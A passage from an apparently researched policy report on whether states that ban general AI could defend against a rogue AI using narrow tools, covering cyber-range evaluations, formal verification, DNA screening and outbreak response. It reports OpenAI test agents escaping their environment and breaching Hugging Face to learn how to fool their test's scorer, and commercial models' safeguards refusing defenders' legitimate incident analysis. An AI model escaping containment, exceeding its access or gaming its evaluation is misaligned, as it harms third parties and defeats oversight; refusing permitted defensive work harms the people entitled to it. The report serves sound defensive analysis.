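Removing options that an attacker could use also takes them away from honest people, who usually want them. A water company that takes its valves offline has to pay people to drive out and turn them. Some options have to stay open, because a bank that refused all payments from strangers would soon lose its customers.

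### People with many narrow tools

One reply is that people would supply the generality their tools lack. In Ashby's terms, a team with hundreds of narrow tools has a very large range of responses, and it can ask engineers for a new tool when no existing one fits an attack.

The Go studies give this reply some support. People can easily handle the ring positions that defeat KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues say novices can quickly learn how. A fairly ordinary player who took advice from KataGo but could overrule it might therefore have beaten the attacker. This is a conjecture, and it assumes the player would look at the board instead of trusting KataGo's forecast.

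Queen shows how much a specialist can add to a generalist. It combines a chess network from the Leela family with a small general language model that reads the network's internal signals. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the chess network in an early version of Queen with a written description of the board, Queen's rating fell from 1782 to 514. Queen plays less well than the chess network inside it, however. Under the strict reading of the ban, Queen might be illegal because it contains a general language model. In that case, a human player would have to take the language model's place and would work much more slowly.

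### The problem of speed

Narrow tools can respond to a familiar attack as quickly as any general AI. The response slows when the tools do not recognise an attack and a person has to investigate. Suppose a national response centre has 30 analysts who each need 20 minutes to deal with an unexplained alert, so together they can handle 90 an hour. If the attacker causes 900 an hour, 6,480 alerts will be unread after an eight-hour shift, including the dangerous ones. Ten times as many analysts could keep up with that rate, but the attacker might double it by running more copies of itself. In effect, Ashby's law applies to time as well, because defenders need enough responses per hour.

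The attacker also needs time to invent new attacks. Training the ring attack took about 2,200 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. A thousand chips might have done it in a little over two days if the work divided perfectly. Adapting it to a repaired KataGo took another 1,155 chip-days. Human institutions could probably cope with a new kind of attack every few days, but not with one every few minutes. Nobody knows which pace is closer to what a rogue general AI could manage, and Go is a poor guide to how long inventing an attack on a power grid would take.

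People can also save time by making decisions in advance. A grid operator might let a program disconnect any substation that receives an unexplained command, and review the decision afterwards. This is fast and needs no general AI. But an attacker who learned the rule could black out a city by sending its substations harmless, unexplained commands.

Attacks that need lorries, laboratories or factories give people more time to think, so the reply is much stronger for those than for attacks carried out entirely in software.

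### Coordination and deception

Somebody also has to connect the tools' reports. With 30 tools, there are 435 pairs of reports to compare. If each tool raises a false alarm on 1% of days, independently of the others, there will be at least one false alarm on about 95 days a year. If the response centre acts only when at least two tools raise an alarm on the same day, it will respond to false alarms on about 13 days a year. But a patient attacker could then avoid setting off two alarms together by working in one domain at a time.

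A program could compare the reports faster than analysts. But to recognise an unfamiliar plan, it would have to know something about banking, shipping, chemistry and how people conspire, and a program that knew all this would be hard to call narrow. Compliant states might have to do without such a program under the strict reading of the ban, but the loose reading would let them use a general model that was only allowed to read alerts, which would make coordination much easier.

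The attacker could also deceive the people who run the tools. General models can already play games that involve deception. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) ranks language models at Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their identity and the others try to expose them. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in January 2026, and they also led the chess rankings. Stockfish, a narrow system built for chess, cannot play Werewolf. The rankings only compare language models with each other, so they do not show that either model could fool an experienced official.

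An attacker might not need to speak to any officials if it could mislead their tools. Someone who watched only KataGo's forecast would have seen nothing wrong until it was too late. Better explanations might help, but a system that makes better decisions does not necessarily explain them better. Queen chose better moves than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet its explanations scored 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts, against 3.61 for Sol's. Sol was the judge and may have favoured its own explanations. Still, officials could easily get excellent recommendations with unreliable reasons, which would make it harder to notice when an attacker had misled a tool.

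Some staff should therefore check physical conditions in person, for example by driving to a reservoir and testing the water. Such checks can cover only a few sites a day, so they are most useful against attacks that take days or weeks to do damage.

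## Cyber defence with narrow systems

An attack carried out entirely in software may leave no time for in-person visits, so cyber defence is a hard test for compliant states. Defenders have to find flaws in their software, repair them, and detect and expel anyone who still breaks in. Narrow tools already help with all four tasks. But the slowest part is installing repairs on old equipment, and more capable tools do little to speed that up.

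### From finding a flaw to expelling an intruder

A security flaw is a mistake that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers never intended. A narrow tool called a fuzzer looks for flaws by feeding a program millions of malformed inputs and recording which ones make it crash. Google's free fuzzing service has helped open-source projects find more than 10,000 security flaws, nearly all of them without a language model. Fuzzers are much worse at finding flaws that don't cause a crash, such as one that makes a banking website show customers each other's statements.

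After a programmer writes a patch for a flaw, everyone who uses the program has to install it, which often takes longer than writing it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later, but many computers, including some in English hospitals, still did not have it.

The delay is longest for old equipment. The operator of a water pump may have to wait for the manufacturer, if it still exists, to test the patch, and then for a day when the pump can stop. Suppose it takes 30 days to find a flaw and 10 to write the patch, and the plant stops for maintenance once a year, so the average wait to install the patch is about 180 days. If AI cuts each of the first two stages to one day, the total falls by only 17%, from 220 days to 182. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what the patch repaired, so publishing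 a patch puts everyone who hasn't installed it in more danger.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also tells them to disconnect any old system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Disconnecting a system is not always practical, because a hospital may need its old scanner to send images to doctors.

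Narrow systems are also good at detecting intruders whose behaviour resembles earlier attacks. Their main weakness is false alarms. If a company records ten million events a day and its detector wrongly flags one in 10,000, analysts will get 1,000 false alarms a day. A real attack that sets off 20 alarms will account for about 2% of that day's alarms.

To expel an intruder, defenders isolate the affected machines, cancel stolen passwords and rebuild the machines from clean copies. Ordinary scripts can do all of this quickly. Finding out how far the intruder got is harder, and it matters because one stolen password left active may let the intruder back in.

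### What general systems can do as attackers

The best public measurements of AI attackers come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI defines the length of each task in its cyber test suite as the time a human expert would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, which AISI usually sets at 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes.

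In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November it had estimated eight months. The faster rate multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 in a year, and the slower one by 2.8. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems on software tasks in general, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours, so the suite can barely show the limits of its ability. Six tasks is a very small sample, though, and some of their lengths are experts' guesses. AISI does not know whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It capped how much text each model could process per task, so the results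 understate what the models can do.

Each of these tasks tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack on a company combines many in sequence. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solution, in April 2026. Another range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment.

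On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the range's designers planted no route for the attacker to find. The network was divided into three separate sections and had protected administrator workstations and software that monitored each machine for attacks. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section.

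| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | No complete solution; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
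| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run; median 15.4 hours and $168 |

The Zero Energy result matters most for compliant states because the models had to invent their own methods, an ability that would be hardest to match with narrow defences. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

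But the test was easier than an attack on a well-run company. It had no security team, human or AI, to respond. AISI had also switched off an important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

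Tests on real products give more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes challenges on real software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. So some targets still withstand the best general systems, although success rates on the others rose substantially within a few months.

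Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it should not reassure defenders, because it means that two companies had such a model.

A defector might not need to train its own general AI. Haigh said AISI's findings suggest that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the best models. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, though AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability. A ban could stop new releases but would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

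### What AI has done for defenders

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two contests that show what defenders could gain from AI with and without language models. In its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, seven programs found flaws, attacked each other and patched themselves without human help. They used fuzzing and logical analysis, so they would be legal even under the strict reading of "narrow". But they ran on a simplified operating system that DARPA had written for the contest. The winning program, Mayhem, then entered a hacking competition against human teams and finished last.

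The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software in which DARPA had planted flaws. Seven teams' programs searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

These results are encouraging because they include repairs, which fuzzers cannot write. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the contest did not require any operator to install a patch. The finalists combined fuzzers with commercial language models. Under the strict reading, compliant states would have to remove the language models and lose much of the ability to write patches. Under the loose reading, the programs would be legal as long as their owners used them only to find and repair flaws.

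In 2026 AI companies began giving defenders early access to their strongest models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest technology companies a head start on fixing flaws that its Mythos Preview model might find, and OpenAI expanded a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. Epoch AI puts the cost of Project Glasswing at more than $100 million. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that Anthropic's partners also received the newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved both of AISI's earlier ranges.

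The British government has used frontier AI in a similar way. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two pilot schemes helped to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain. AISI also tried several frontier models on a copy of a system it runs, and each found something worth patching. AISI thinks any recent language model would probably be useful for this.

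All these programmes use general models, so the strict reading would end them. The loose reading would probably allow them, since each company decides who may use its model and for what. But a state that kept Astra for defence would be keeping the kind of system it most feared, because OpenAI treats Astra as having reached its "Critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

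Reporting more flaws also does not help if nobody acts on the reports. The NCSC has proposed a "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would respond to attacks in real time. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the training firm Immersive asks whether organisations would fix what the agents found or let the reports "disappear into the abyss". Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout adds that AI cannot compensate for unpatched systems or confusion about who is responsible for them. He also warns that an automated response in a hospital or factory could be as disruptive as the attack.

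### Software with a mathematical proof

Defenders would have less need to search for flaws if they could prove that a program had none of a certain kind. Formal verification does this by proving mathematically that code meets its specification, an exact statement of what the code should do.

A small program that returns the larger of two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years, but a proof that the program meets its specification covers every pair. The specification might require the result to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. If its writer forgot the second condition, a program that always returned the largest possible number would pass. The proof would still be valid, because it shows only that the program meets the specification, not that the specification is right.

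The best-known example is seL4, a kernel that a team in Australia verified in 2009. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program may read, change or run. The team wrote a specification and proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code could never do anything the specification did not allow. This rules out many common flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

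Later proofs showed that a correctly configured kernel prevents one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. For some processors, the team also proved that the machine code matched the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code.

These guarantees assume that the processor works as its manual describes. The original proof also assumed that a few hundred lines of low-level code and the code that starts the kernel were correct. The proofs do not rule out an attacker learning secrets by measuring how long operations take, and they do not cover the programs that run on top of the kernel. A flawed banking program on seL4 can still pay the wrong person, although the flaw will not let an attacker take over the kernel.

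DARPA tested this kind of protection in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which included an uncrewed version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. Professional attackers had easily taken over the original aircraft. Engineers then rebuilt critical parts of its software and used seL4 to separate those parts from unverified software. The attackers had six weeks to try again, starting with control of the camera software. They could crash that software, but they could not break out of it or interfere with the flight.

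This is some of the best evidence that a barrier can hold against a skilled opponent who is already inside. An attacker might still bring the helicopter down by means the proof does not cover, such as jamming its radio, sending a false GPS signal or stealing a password. Six weeks of human effort also cannot show what a general AI would find in the unverified parts. But if the proof's assumptions were true, it would be equally valid against a general AI.

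The main obstacle to formal verification is the labour it requires. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, or roughly one person-year for every 435 lines of code. At that rate, the Linux kernel, with more than 30 million lines, would need about 69,000 person-years, and probably more, because it was not designed to be verified. States could verify the small programs that isolate other software, as HACMS did, but not all the software they use.

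In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which promotes work on emerging technologies, argue that most of the techniques for building largely secure systems have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. They see the problem as adoption, because a multi-trillion-dollar industry already rests on insecure foundations. They suggest growing secure systems inside the existing ones, for example by running Linux on top of seL4, and compare this to building codes that require owners to reinforce old buildings against earthquakes whenever they renovate. The approach is realistic about costs, but it is slow, and a rogue AI could attack systems that had not yet been secured.

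Formal verification would be legal under both readings. The program that checks a proof is small and narrow, and people can write the proof themselves. A general AI might write proofs much faster, but it would be illegal under the strict reading.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' cyber skills with their usual safeguards reduced, but had not instructed them to attack Hugging Face. This is the best-documented case of defenders facing an autonomous AI attacker, although Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests.

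*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the core of the attack from 8 July and its peak from 11 to 13 July. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, about 700 of which joined the attack. These 700 attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises an analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which estimated that the intrusion lasted about four days, including one quiet day.

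Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. Its monitoring system used a language model to sort security alerts, and several related alerts together revealed the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen passwords and keys. The agents obtained some internal datasets, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents had moved between its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

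Staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agents had done. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so they blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

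OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face only about a week after the attack peaked. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Its staff discovered the agents' role on 20 July, after an alert the day before about other unusual activity. OpenAI then stopped the test, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models mainly responsible. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company admits earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

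The case gives some support to the view that compliant states could cope. A company with no control over the attacker detected and expelled it, and most of the repairs were ordinary. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the remedies are old ones, such as isolating programs that run untrusted code and giving each account as little access as possible.

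Hugging Face used more than narrow tools, however. Under the strict reading, it would have lost both the language model that sorted its alerts and the one that analysed the attack. Without them, its staff could still have rebuilt the machines and cancelled the passwords, but they might have noticed the attack later and would probably have spent days reconstructing it. Nobody knows whether simpler software would have connected the same alerts.

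The loose reading would allow both models if Hugging Face used them only for defence. But the refusals show how such a rule could fail. It relies on limits on use, and the commercial models' limits blocked Hugging Face while the attacker ignored them. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the attack, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Governments could approve defenders in advance, but attackers can also target organisations that have not been approved.

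Hugging Face recommends that defenders keep a capable model ready on their own computers. The chip-maker Nvidia drew a similar conclusion and launched an alliance to give defenders open models they can inspect and adapt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open models might help attackers more than defenders in some cases. Both could be right, because a hospital with its own unrestricted model is better prepared, but a thief could copy the model, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether anyone was misusing it.

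Hugging Face also had an easier opponent than compliant states might face. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to survive or do as much damage as possible. They had an owner who could eventually turn them off, whereas a system nobody controlled could have moved on to another company after Hugging Face expelled it. Hugging Face also has far more technical expertise than a typical water company. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, responded to this and similar incidents by warning that relying only on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

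### Hardening software before a ban

Compliant states could use general AI to strengthen their software before the ban takes effect, then give up the AI and keep the improved software. Karnofsky's defensive deployment and Aguirre's plan for provably secure software both contain parts of this idea. The approach is attractive because a patch written by general AI is still legal under any definition of "narrow". A mathematical proof that the software is secure is even better, because defenders can check it without trusting the AI that wrote it.

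The simplest version would extend the early-access programmes. Governments would use the best existing models to search for flaws in the software that runs power grids, hospitals and banks, and pay people to install the patches. The AI Cyber Challenge and the British pilots suggest that the search is affordable. Installation is the bottleneck. If open models are four to six months behind the best ones and plants install patches during a yearly maintenance stop, attackers could have comparable tools before half the plants had installed a patch.

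Patching also removes only the flaws that the defenders' model can find. Suppose a set of programs has 1,000 serious flaws, and the best model before the ban finds 95% of them, leaving 50. A defector that later builds a better system might find a fifth of those, giving it ten ways in when it may need only one. Patching would still slow the attacker down, but protection would last much longer if defenders removed a whole class of flaws, either by rewriting the most important programs with proofs that they lack such flaws or by isolating those programs from everything else.

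A general AI might also hide a weakness in the code it wrote. Proofs would catch many weaknesses that affected the properties they covered, but no others. Governments could have several models from different companies review each other's work, though models with similar training might miss the same things. The safest approach would be to let AI find flaws freely while people or narrow tools checked every change to critical code.

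The greatest danger is that a model good enough to harden the world's software is probably also good enough to attack it. If states postponed the ban until they had such a model, a defector who stole or kept a copy would start with a far stronger system. Testing the model's cyber skills would also be dangerous. The Hugging Face attack began as such a test, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would strictly limit this testing while engineers patched the flaws involved.

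The case for hardening is therefore much better when states use models that already exist. These can find more flaws than most organisations can repair, so a stronger model would mostly add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. More maintenance staff, replacements for old equipment and deadlines for installing patches would reduce that backlog. Peterson and colleagues doubt that fear alone would lead to these changes. They expect that after a major breach, organisations would put even more effort into familiar methods that do not work, because those methods count as best practice.

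Any hardening would also weaken over time, because programmers add features and replace old software, and every change can introduce new flaws. After the ban, the strict reading would require people to find those flaws with fuzzers and proof checkers, while the loose reading would let them keep some of the models that did the original hardening. States could reduce the work by keeping the most critical programs small and changing them rarely. This is quite feasible for a program that controls a dam's gates, but much harder for a bank that has to add new services every month.

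## Biological defence with narrow systems

Disease is a more stable problem for defenders than software, which needs constant repair because every program has its own flaws. An airborne virus has to reach somebody's lungs, and a good filter will catch it on the way whether it came from a bat, a laboratory or a rogue general AI. This makes biology look like the best field for compliant states, and it is a large part of Buterin's general case for defensive technology.

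The claim is most true of filters and masks, which work on particles regardless of who designed them. It is only partly true of vaccines, because each one protects against a particular pathogen and its close relatives, and a designer who knew about the vaccine could try to make a pathogen that evades it. It is least true of screening DNA orders, which requires somebody to recognise the danger before anyone falls ill.

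### Screening DNA orders

A pathogen that an AI designs on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, and making it nearly always requires synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains.

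According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, roughly 200 companies worldwide supply gene-length DNA, and about 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union. The institute and its research partners assessed more than 200 other points where governments could intervene, and thought none of them as promising as the DNA supply chain.

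Sources disagree about how many suppliers have to screen. ChinaTalk argues that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. IFP disputes this, citing a model it built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. The model follows a bad actor who may be deterred, may meet a supplier that screens, and may try again after a refusal. In the model, patchy screening had almost no benefit, but the benefit rose quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screened. IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

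A rough calculation shows why screening might be useful even if only some suppliers do it. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise the danger, a dangerous order to a random supplier has a 72% chance of raising an alarm. Someone who tries three times has a 63% chance of getting at least one order through, but a 98% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Such screening is much better at detecting attempts than at blocking them, so its value depends on whether the police respond in time.

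IFP also relies on deterrence, and compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. The comparison is reasonable for a human defector, who has much to fear from the police. Although the alarms would still work against a system that nobody controls, the comparison is much weaker there, since such a system cannot go to prison and the people placing its orders might not know what they were for.

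Until recently, suppliers of synthetic DNA mostly regulated themselves. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack argues that companies that skip screening may win the orders that companies that screen refuse. He runs a DNA-synthesis company that already screens, so he would gain from a rule requiring his competitors to do the same, but this does not make him wrong about the incentive.

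On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test their screening tools. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised.

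The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded buyers. American rules may still influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, find that adoption remains uneven worldwide and that many suppliers have no legal duty to screen.

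Narrow AI could make compliance cheaper. Checking a customer means going through publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's. However, language models are well suited to reading such varied documents, so some of this saving might be lost under the strict reading of "narrow".

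### A gap in the screening tools

A screening tool that looks for known sequences may miss an unfamiliar one that does the same thing. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., *Science*, 2025), a Microsoft-led study, tested whether AI could exploit this weakness. The researchers used freely available protein-design software to change the sequences of proteins of concern while keeping their structure. The screening tools could not reliably detect the rewritten versions.

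The team then worked quietly with suppliers and tool developers on a patch. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that this took ten months and that the team distributed the patch to DNA-synthesis companies around the world. The patched tools detected, on average, 97% of the rewritten versions most likely to work, according to computer predictions. The experiment took place entirely on computers, so it does not show how many of the rewritten proteins would have been dangerous.

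The design software was itself narrow, which is the most important detail for a narrow-only regime. A ban on general AI would leave the software legal, and a rogue system could download it as easily as a student can. The ban therefore would not remove this threat, though it may leave fewer people able to use the software well. The repair is encouraging because people found the gap and mostly closed it with specialised tools, without a general AI.

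They also had ten months without an attack. A rogue general AI might look for new gaps continuously and find some before the defenders do. Eric Horvitz, who led the Microsoft project, expects such weaknesses to keep appearing. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks it will be harder to predict which future synthetic proteins could be dangerous. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that list-based tools will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time. NIST has a similar concern about AI-designed sequences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), which adds that designs still have to be built and tested and may not work.

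Even longtime advocates of screening are now more cautious about it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) remain optimistic, but they say that recent technical advances already require changes to their strategy, and that screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped. They write for Sentinel Bio, which funds this work, and Alexanian also helped to write the Microsoft study. They have started a second programme on other parts of the supply chain, such as contract laboratories. Compliant states should probably plan for screening to stop many attacks but miss some.

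### Early warning from sewage and hospitals

If screening fails, the next chance to detect an attack comes after people are infected. In 2022, British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage over several months and offered children extra vaccine doses, although doctors had reported no cases of paralysis. That is about as well as an early-warning system can work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, changes in virus levels in sewage often appeared several days before changes in confirmed cases.

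Laboratories already knew to look for both of these viruses. To catch a new one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, nearly all of which comes from harmless bacteria and other ordinary sources. A narrow program can do most of the sorting by matching familiar fragments to known organisms, then flag any others that become steadily more common. If an infection doubles every four days, its share of the sample should rise about elevenfold in two weeks. This method does not require knowing what the fragments do, so it is difficult to evade with an unfamiliar design.

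The program will raise false alarms, because many harmless things also multiply in sewage and ordinary winter viruses spread quickly every year. It may also miss a very small outbreak that leaves too few fragments in the sample. Sequencing samples from hospital patients partly avoids this problem, because a sick person's sample contains far more of the virus than a sewage sample does. A test that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco described in 2024 detected about 94% of the respiratory viruses that standard tests found, and gave results within a day. But it can only detect infections in people who go to a hospital that uses it. If an infection spread for weeks before anyone felt ill, sewage testing would give an earlier warning.

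None of this technology requires general AI, and much of the shortfall is in coverage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on another series of RAND crisis exercises, proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, among other capabilities. Most of the world's cities do not routinely sequence sewage, and a rogue system could choose to start an outbreak in one of them.

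### Why a vaccine comes too late to be the first barrier

The value of early warning depends on how fast the disease spreads. In an illustrative outbreak that begins with 100 cases and doubles every four days, the total reaches 10,000 after 6.6 doublings, or about 27 days, and 100,000 after about 40 days. Raising the alarm at 10,000 cases instead of 100,000 gives the authorities about 13 extra days and a tenth as many cases to contain.

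Now assume that scientists deliver a vaccine 100 days after the earlier alarm. Without any slowdown, the outbreak could double 25 more times by then, growing about 34 million-fold and producing some forty times as many cases as there are people on Earth. Real outbreaks slow as they run out of people to infect, but this one would have reached nearly everybody it could before the first dose was ready.

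Developing a vaccine in 100 days would also be much faster than anything achieved so far. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, adopted that target after Covid-19. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. The vaccine had prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in its trial. IFP notes that low-income countries lacked adequate coverage for more than two years, even though the vaccine rollout was the fastest in history.

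Narrow AI is very good at designing vaccines, but that step was already quick. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the genome. If a protein-design program had done it in two minutes, the 326 days would have become 324. Trials, manufacturing and distribution took up nearly all the remaining time. AI could still help by designing vaccines that cover whole families of viruses in advance, which would let companies run the early trials before an outbreak. It might also predict which candidates will fail, though regulators would still want the others tested on people.

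Existing drugs can reach patients sooner than new ones. In June 2020 a large British trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals had used for decades, cut deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Paxlovid, a newer drug that reduced hospital admissions and deaths by almost 90% in its main trial, reached American patients only at the end of 2021. A narrow program that searched existing medicines for possible treatments could therefore be more useful in the first few months than a program that invented new drugs. But dexamethasone reduced deaths without slowing the spread, and in the illustrative outbreak hospitals would have been full within weeks.

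While scientists work on the vaccine, governments need another way to slow the outbreak. Masks and air-cleaning equipment work before anyone fully understands the pathogen, and they are ready when the alarm is raised if governments have bought them beforehand.

### Masks and clean air

An N95 mask, the standard American disposable respirator, filters at least 95% of the test particles that are hardest to catch. The best filters for reusable rubber respirators stop 99.97%. Because air leaks around the edges of both kinds of respirator, American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator cuts what its wearer inhales by a factor of ten, although the best filters would cut it by a factor of several thousand if there were no leaks.

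This is still enough to slow an outbreak greatly. The table continues the illustrative example. Each infected person infects three others about 6.3 days later, so cases again double every four days. Everyone wears protection outside the home from the day of the alarm, but 40% of infections happen at home, where nobody wears it. An ordinary mask stops half of the virus on its way out and half on its way in, so a quarter of infections still occur when both people wear one. A good respirator stops 90% each way, which leaves 1%.

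| Protection outside the home | New infections per case | Doubling time | Cases 100 days after an alarm at 10,000 | Cases 100 days after an alarm at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 days | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |
| Ordinary masks | 1.65 | About 9 days | 27 million | 270 million |
| Good respirators | 1.2 | About 22 days | 220,000 | 2.2 million |

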